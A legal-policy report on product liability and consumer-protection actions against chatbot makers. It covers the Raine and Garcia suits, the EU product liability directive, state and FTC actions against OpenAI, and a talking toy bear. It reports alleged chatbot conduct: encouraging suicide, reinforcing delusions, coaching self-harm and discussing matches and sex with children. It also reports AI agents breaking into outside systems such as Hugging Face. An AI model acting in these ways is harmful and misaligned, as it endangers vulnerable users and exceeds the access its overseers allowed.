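Proving that the alternative design would have made a difference is harder. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so experts would have to replay a conversation many times under both designs and compare how often each gave a dangerous answer. That comparison is valid only until the first changed answer, because the user might have replied differently after that. A defence-side analysis, Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), lists injury, causation and feasible alternative design as the traditional requirements that still limit these claims.

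### The test applied to Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. They have not yet had to prove these claims at trial.

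The parents asked the court to order OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically, check users' ages and give parents controls. Each of these could be the alternative design. If the count of 377 is right, OpenAI could already detect the danger, and the safer design only had to respond to it.

The main drawback is that the chatbot becomes less useful. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are in real danger, and a filter flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would cut off 135 people in danger and about 1,000 who were not, such as novelists, nurses and students. Some of the 135 might also have been better off if they had been able to keep talking. OpenAI could defend its choice fairly well against that alternative.

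A gentler rule, one that alerted a parent or a trained reviewer after 20 flagged messages, would be harder to argue against. It would spare most of the 1,000, and by his parents' count it would have applied to Adam Raine many times over. A company that sells to adults as well as children could still object on privacy grounds, but those objections are weaker for a 16-year-old.

OpenAI's main defence concerns causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it told the court that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The filing, as quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, also mentions repeated refusals to answer his questions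 about self-harm. The referrals help both sides, because they show a safeguard working but also show that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation.

OpenAI also blames misuse, citing its terms, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass its safeguards. This defence is weaker because product law generally requires makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore the terms of use.

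In September 2025, a month after the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls. In October, Character.AI, another chatbot company that families had sued, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. The lawsuits probably contributed to both decisions, though politicians and regulators were also pressing the companies. In strict-liability cases, California lets plaintiffs tell the jury about a later fix like these, while federal courts generally do not allow it as proof of a defect.

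### Is a chatbot a product?

The first major case to consider whether product-liability law applies to chatbots was in a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a fictional character on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, where Character's founders had developed the underlying technology. Her claims included strict liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive marketing. The defence argued that the app was a service rather than a product and that its output was protected speech (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

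On 21 May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of defects included the lack of age checks and of reporting tools. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Judges at this stage assume that the plaintiff's facts are true, so the order did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The case settled in January 2026, and no appeal court reviewed the order. Commentators disagree about how much the order decided. K&L Gates says that the court treated the app as a product, while *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that the court did so for the purposes of the motion, without holding that the app is a product. Either way, other courts don't have to follow the order.

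The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge's distinction makes no sense. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), he argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. His argument is hard to accept for a missing age check, which a court can describe without quoting any conversation. It is stronger for a character that tells a child it loves him, because the alleged defect is then the words themselves.

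An older case shows why courts hesitate. In 1988 two people picked and ate mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an article from the free-speech group FIRE, describes their suit against the publisher. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as a tool, like a compass.

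A chatbot's general answer about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, but a plan it writes for one patient is more like the chart. In a recent suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product. In its motion to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that it is (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Google similarly argued in May 2026, in a father's suit over his son's suicide, that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). The father alleges that Google's chatbot,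 Gemini, drew his son into a series of imaginary missions and then encouraged him to leave his body and join it (Bloomberg, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

Plaintiffs suing over chatbots can cite the litigation over social media. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the federal judge handling more than 2,200 of those cases considered how each feature works rather than whether the product is a physical object, and let claims of negligent design proceed. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot's main feature is the way it writes, which is harder to separate from its content than endless scrolling is from the posts people scroll through.

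### Speech and platform immunity

In Garcia, the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Goldman replies that stringing words together is what speech means, and he is probably right that a higher court would have found the judge's reasoning thin. But the suits would not automatically fail if courts called the output speech, because people can already sue over some kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation. A court would look harder at a rule that made a company liable for what its chatbot discussed than at one about age checks.

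Online platforms have a further defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This defence is weaker for chatbots, because ChatGPT composes its own answers, whereas Facebook's users write their own posts. A developer could reply that a chatbot's answers derive from the user's prompt and from text that other people wrote. The courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers them.

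The Section 230 defence has failed even for companies that host other people's posts. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. In addressing that defence, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. If that reasoning survives an appeal, it should help people who sue over a chatbot's design.

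### The suits that followed

Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). In February 2026 a judge approved coordinating twelve cases, including Raine, in San Francisco (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

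The motion for coordination described eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Age checks and parental controls are the easiest alternative designs to describe, but they would not have protected the six adults, whose cases depend more on how the model behaved.

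By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more in October. One concerns a 15-year-old whose family says he had no history of mental illness. In November a 13-year-old girl sued Google over conversations with Gemini on her school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) lists a claim under California's new law on companion chatbots, along with the usual claims of defective design and failure to warn.

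Other suits concern people whom a user attacked. In one, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions that led him to kill his 83-year-old mother. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case while a related case proceeded in state court. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

In a lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This is a serious defence because American law seldom requires a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime. It is weaker in the suits over the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people, because OpenAI had banned the shooter's account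 eight months earlier. She opened another account after the ban.

The law firm Edelson (2026), which represents some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI's safety staff judged the user a credible threat to real people and urged the company to tell the police, but that its leaders overruled them. If a jury believed this, the company's knowledge would matter more than the chatbot's design, and negligence would be a better fit than product liability. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

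### Europe's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) lists software as a product, and a recital confirms that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still governs earlier products. It may be hard to tell which directive applies to a chatbot that went on sale in 2022, but replacing its model would probably count as a substantial modification, and the new directive treats a substantially modified product as new for some purposes.

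A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to learn or gain new features after sale. The claimant does not have to prove an alternative design, although one would be useful evidence.

The same recital excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A chatbot's maker could therefore argue, as in the United States, that a harmful answer is only information. That argument should be harder to win in Europe. Producing answers is most of what a chatbot does, so the rule that AI systems are products would hardly apply to chatbots if all their answers were excluded.

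The maker also stays liable for defects that arise after sale while the product is under its control, including defects caused by updates, by what the system learns or by a missing security update. The developer of a hosted model nearly always keeps that control. Anyone else who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

If a case like Raine arose in Lyon under the new law, the parents would first present enough evidence, such as chat logs, to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose its safety tests and its records of flagged messages, while protecting trade secrets. The court would presume that the chatbot was defective if the developer refused, if the chatbot had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

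The parents would also have to show that the defect caused the death. The court would presume this if the harm was typical of the defect. If technical complexity still made the proof excessively difficult, they would need to show only that a defect, or its link to the death, was likely. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions. American plaintiffs can already demand a defendant's documents, but plaintiffs in most European countries have much less access, so disclosure may be the bigger change.

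The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, or lost profits on their own. If a recruitment tool unfairly ranked a woman lower, she would have to rely on equality law.

The European directive covers a model supplied as a component. If a talking toy bear told a child how to light matches and the child was burned, the family could sue the toymaker, and also the model's developer if a defect in the model made the bear defective. The developer could avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the bear's design or in the toymaker's instructions. In Garcia, the judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, but partly because Google had allegedly helped to build its models into the app. The directive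 does not require such help, so it may apply to a developer that only sold access to its model.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights would probably qualify. The directive's text does not settle whether a large company would qualify if it gives weights away to attract customers to its other services. If a toymaker built an exempt model into its bear, the toymaker would still be liable for the whole product, so the family would still have someone to sue.

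Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. By 17 August 2026 Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and eight others, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, had published bills, according to the law firm Covington. Claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the national law, because the directive does not apply directly.

Each state can decide whether to let a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Most of the states that Covington checked plan to keep this defence, but Finland's draft leaves it out. Developers of frontier models could often use it, since nobody yet knows how to test for some kinds of misbehaviour. It will become harder to use as testing improves.

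### Two other proposals

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, such as the job applicant, therefore depend on each country's rules of proof.

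US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design and inadequate warnings. This would end the dispute in the Florida State and Gemini cases over whether a chatbot is a product, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Congress has not passed the bill.

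### What the lawsuits reveal, and when

Lawsuits can reveal facts that no test or incident report has made public. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with the release due on 8 December. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried to keep all of them secret, and that the judge agreed to withhold only parts, including advice on weapons and explosives. Researchers will be able to read how the model responded over a long series of real conversations, which an incident report would probably have summarised in a paragraph.

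This evidence arrives late, however. Garcia's case settled without a trial almost two years after her son died. The Raine case has been in court for more than 15 months, and Swift expects the litigation in San Francisco to last for years. Developers often replace a model within months, so a jury may judge a design that is no longer in use. The verdict could still influence the next design if the same fault is likely to recur.

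Courts can move faster when a plaintiff can identify a specific danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared a former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The following Monday, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked and hand over his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

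The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much harm chatbots do. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to it. That would be about 50,000 deaths a year, and some of those users would have discussed suicide with the chatbot. If it also persuaded 2,000 other people to seek help, those people would not appear in any lawsuit.

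Now suppose the chatbot raised the risk by 2%, causing 1,000 more deaths. A family with only these statistics could show about a 2% chance that the chatbot caused the death, but a civil court requires proof that it more likely than not did. Statistics alone meet that standard only when a product more than doubles the risk. A family with damning chat logs might still win, but most of the 1,000 families would not have such evidence. Lawsuits therefore work much better for severe harm to one person than for a small increase in risk for millions.

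Apart from the limits on what a developer could pay, lawsuits are poorly suited to catastrophes because people may be unable to sue before the harm occurs. The lawyers consulted for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could. American courts normally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has already happened or is about to happen. The woman who feared her former partner could show this, but someone worried about a future AI-enabled attack usually could not.

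## Consumer-protection enforcement against AI companies

A government can sue an AI company even when no family can prove what caused a death. Every American state has a law against misleading or unfair business practices, usually enforced by its attorney general, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar law nationally. These laws are much older than chatbots and do not require companies to test products or get approval before release. Between June and October 2026, at least ten states sued OpenAI under such laws.

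### Deception and unfairness

A business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that is likely to affect what they buy or how they use a product. When a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC judges what is reasonable from that group's point of view, so an advertisement for teenagers must not mislead an ordinary teenager. An omission can also be deceptive. The FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied claim that it is fit for the purpose it is sold for. Fair notes in an outline of advertising law that the agency does not have to prove that anyone was injured.

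Under the FTC's policy statement, a consumer injury is unfair if it is substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This test does not require a misleading claim.

If a chatbot discusses self-harm with 13-year-olds for hours, the injury is clearly substantial. Parents could hardly avoid it if they had no way to see or limit the conversations, but a company that offers parental controls could reply that those controls gave them a way to do so. It could also argue that some teenagers benefit from having somewhere to talk. The agency would have to show that a safer design could have kept most of that benefit.

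This test can deal with harms that private lawsuits handle badly, such as a small rise in suicide risk spread over millions of users. An agency could estimate the total number of extra deaths without identifying which deaths were the extra ones, though it would still need good evidence that the risk had risen.

### When a safety claim becomes a promise

A statement such as "We care deeply about safety" is too vague for a court to find false. But "We test every model for dangerous advice to teenagers before release" is a factual claim, and a company that made it would have misled its customers if it had skipped the test once. The FTC also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Consumer-protection law doesn't order developers to test their chatbots, but a developer that wants to advertise its chatbot as safe has to test it first.

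A safety claim can also mislead if the test behind it is weak. A developer might put 100 dangerous questions to its model, count 99 refusals and advertise a chatbot that is "99% safe for teens". A model that answers 4% of such questions would still refuse at least 99 in about one test in eleven. Even if the refusal rate was accurate, the claim could mislead if the developer tested only single questions, because teenagers hold conversations lasting hours.

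In 2023 the FTC demanded OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy. According to the law firm FKKS, it also asked for everything OpenAI had said about the products' limits and risks, and for any research into how consumers understood them. Investigators can compare such statements with the company's internal test results.

A system card is a less obvious promise than an advertisement. Most users never open one, so an AI company could argue that nothing in it affects their choices. That argument is weaker when a business reads the card before building on the model, or when the company repeats the card's results in its marketing.

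Companies can reduce this risk by making fewer specific claims, which gives them a reason not to publish test results. The state frontier laws partly counter this by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, but only for catastrophic risks. None of these laws requires a developer to publish, for example, how often its chatbot flatters a user who is having delusions.

### Ten state suits against OpenAI

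Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed and profit ahead of safety, disregarded experts' warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida wants damages and a court order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. According to EPIC, a privacy group, it also wants the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance and restrict the collection of children's data.

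On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The eight states share the same outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

The states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceived people, particularly parents, with unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, while the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They point to an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and to age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that allegedly made the app look suitable for children. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

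The complaints also cover rogue agents, citing OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face intrusion. In a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, Iowa asks a court to apply consumer law to work done before any sale.

OpenAI answered that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. A later improvement would not excuse an earlier false claim, but it could persuade a judge that a strict order was no longer necessary.

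Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, alleging deceptive trade practices and violations of a state law on children's online safety. Texas says the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each deceptive practice, surrender of profits and a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas, according to its petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

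The penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. It might treat one misleading advertisement as a single violation, with a penalty of $10,000. If it instead counted each user the advertisement misled, 100,000 users would mean a penalty of up to $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum for a single violation of California's frontier law.

Texas also asks the court to bar OpenAI from releasing a new model to Texans until an outside evaluator, accepted by the court, has "reviewed its safety guardrails and approved its release". No American statute now requires this. The order would impose approval regulation on one company in one state, under a law that has no approval requirement.

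A judge may well refuse to ban all new models, because courts normally fit an order to the violation they have found, and a ban would go well beyond correcting a false advertisement. OpenAI could also raise the free-speech objections that apply to licensing. If the judge agreed to the order, someone would still have to decide what the evaluator should test and how good the results had to be.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of the ten states' claims are true.

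### What a settlement could require

The states are repeating a strategy they used against Meta over social media and children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general took part in that litigation in 2023, compared with eight in October's coordinated action. Meta settled in August 2026 and agreed to change Facebook and Instagram. The settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could cost it about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

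Calvert (2026) explains in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion of the settlement until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay about as much. Settlements can therefore spread design rules through an industry much as regulation does, although no legislature voted on those rules and the competitors did not negotiate them. OpenAI has likewise asked for policies that cover all AI companies.

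### The FTC's study and its investigation

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. It asked how they measure, test and monitor harmful effects "before and after deployment", how they make money from users' engagement, and what they tell parents.

The companies had to answer or challenge the order, but it was part of a study, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) distinguishes from a law-enforcement investigation. Such studies usually end in a staff report and can influence later cases. More than 14 months later, the FTC does not appear to have published a report from this study.

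The FTC moved faster after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer-protection law.

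Each 50-page subpoena covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other companies had received similar demands, but the agency would not name them. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, has warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change its models' design.

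The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead it seeks an order, often through a settlement, and can ask for fines if the company later breaks the order. Such orders commonly last 20 years, and those on data security often require regular outside assessments. A case about one misleading safety claim could therefore lead to checks on models the company has not yet designed.

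### Rules written for companion chatbots

Some states have added AI-specific laws to general consumer law. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not ordinary customer-service bots. The operator must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, publish it, and tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

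A prosecutor who relies on the deception test has to find a misleading claim, but under SB 243, lacking a suicide-prevention procedure is enough for a violation. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, argues that this right lets them act without waiting for a regulator, and lists similar restrictions in New York and Connecticut.

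These laws apply based on what a chatbot does, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. A small company's companion app can fall under SB 243 even though the frontier laws would not cover it. It is less clear when a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion, since some people use it to write spreadsheets while others talk to it every night. Whether the statute applies depends more on what the system can do than on what its maker calls it.

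### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In March 2023, long before the EU's AI Act applied, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no adequate age check, had not told people how it used their data, and had no clear legal basis for training on personal information. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age question, clearer privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

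The 2023 order got results in weeks, whereas the American suits may take years. But the order dealt with data and age checks, and did not require OpenAI to show that ChatGPT's answers were safe for Italian teenagers. The authority later fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly for inadequate age verification.

### Who was responsible for the teddy bear?

Kumma is a toy bear with a built-in chatbot that talked to PIRG's testers about matches and sex. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off FoloToy, the bear's maker, which stopped selling the bear during a safety review and resumed sales later that month. No government agency had ordered either company to act.

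American law already required an outside laboratory to test children's toys such as the bear for physical hazards, including small parts, before sale. No comparable test covers what a toy says. The required tests address the risk that a child will choke on a loose eye, but not the risk that a child will start a bedroom fire after a conversation with the toy about matches.

Consumer law partly fills the gap. FoloToy marketed a talking bear for children, which implied that the bear was suitable for them, and a parent would certainly care whether it explained how to light matches. An agency could call the sale deceptive even if no child had been hurt. It could also call the sale unfair, since parents can't listen to every conversation and better filters would not ruin the toy.

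The FTC has applied the unfairness test to a dangerous physical product before. In its complaint over the Gut Buster, an exercise device with a spring that could snap and injure the user, the agency called the failure to disclose that danger unfair. A printed warning would be a poor remedy for Kumma, though, because few parents would want a bear that came with a warning that it might discuss sex.

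| | FoloToy, the toymaker | OpenAI, the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Outside testing before sale, arranged by FoloToy or its importer | No duty |
| Claims to parents | Must not mislead, including about the toy's fitness for children | Responsible for its own claims about the model |
| Recordings of children | Needs parents' consent | May share the duty if it knowingly collects data from a children's product |
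| What the bear says | General consumer law; SB 243 if the bear counts as a companion | Its own published policies; liability under consumer law is uncertain |
| After a dangerous conversation | Correct the product; may have to report a serious hazard | Can cut off access, but no clear duty to do so |

Most of the duties fall on FoloToy, which chose whom to sell to and wrote the sales pitch. OpenAI controlled the model and could cut off access for every bear that used it. A regulator could still pursue OpenAI if the company had told the public that it kept unsafe children's products off its platform while making little effort to check. PIRG's later finding that several developers barely checked who was signing up would be useful evidence.

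### How far consumer law reaches

The eight states sued 85 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Congress has not passed a frontier-model law in that time, and the European AI Office has only begun asking questions. Resolving a case takes longer than starting one, however, and the states needed almost three years to get a settlement from Meta.

Ten state courts may also rule differently on the same chatbot. OpenAI would probably follow the strictest order everywhere if that required only a small change, such as a clearer warning. A Texas ban on use by minors would be easier to limit to Texas, so a child's protection would depend on which state they lived in.

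Elected officials choose whom to sue, and some of their choices invite suspicion. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued OpenAI while running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that Texas had taken no action against Musk over his company's chatbot, Grok, which let users make fake pornography from photographs, including photographs of children. The claims against OpenAI may still be correct, but such a suit isn't a reliable sign that the defendant's product is more dangerous than its competitors'.

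Enforcement can discourage openness too. OpenAI voluntarily published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the states now quote it in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise another company to say as little as possible about its next incident. Hiding a serious danger from customers can itself be deceptive, which gives companies a reason to disclose, but only for dangers that matter to customers. A legal duty to report incidents would work better, because a company could not protect itself by saying less than its rivals.

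Consumer-protection law gives the least help to people who never used the product. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement describes the model as one OpenAI had "released", but the internal research model was mainly responsible. No consumer had bought that model or seen an advertisement for it, and the hack did not result from Hugging Face believing a false safety claim.

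A state could argue that OpenAI misled ChatGPT's customers about how carefully it ran its laboratory. Even if that argument succeeded, the remedy would mainly address the customers' misplaced trust, and Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim for the damage. Florida's public-nuisance claim may apply more broadly because nuisance law protects the community as well as buyers, but the state would have to persuade a court to apply that law to a chatbot.
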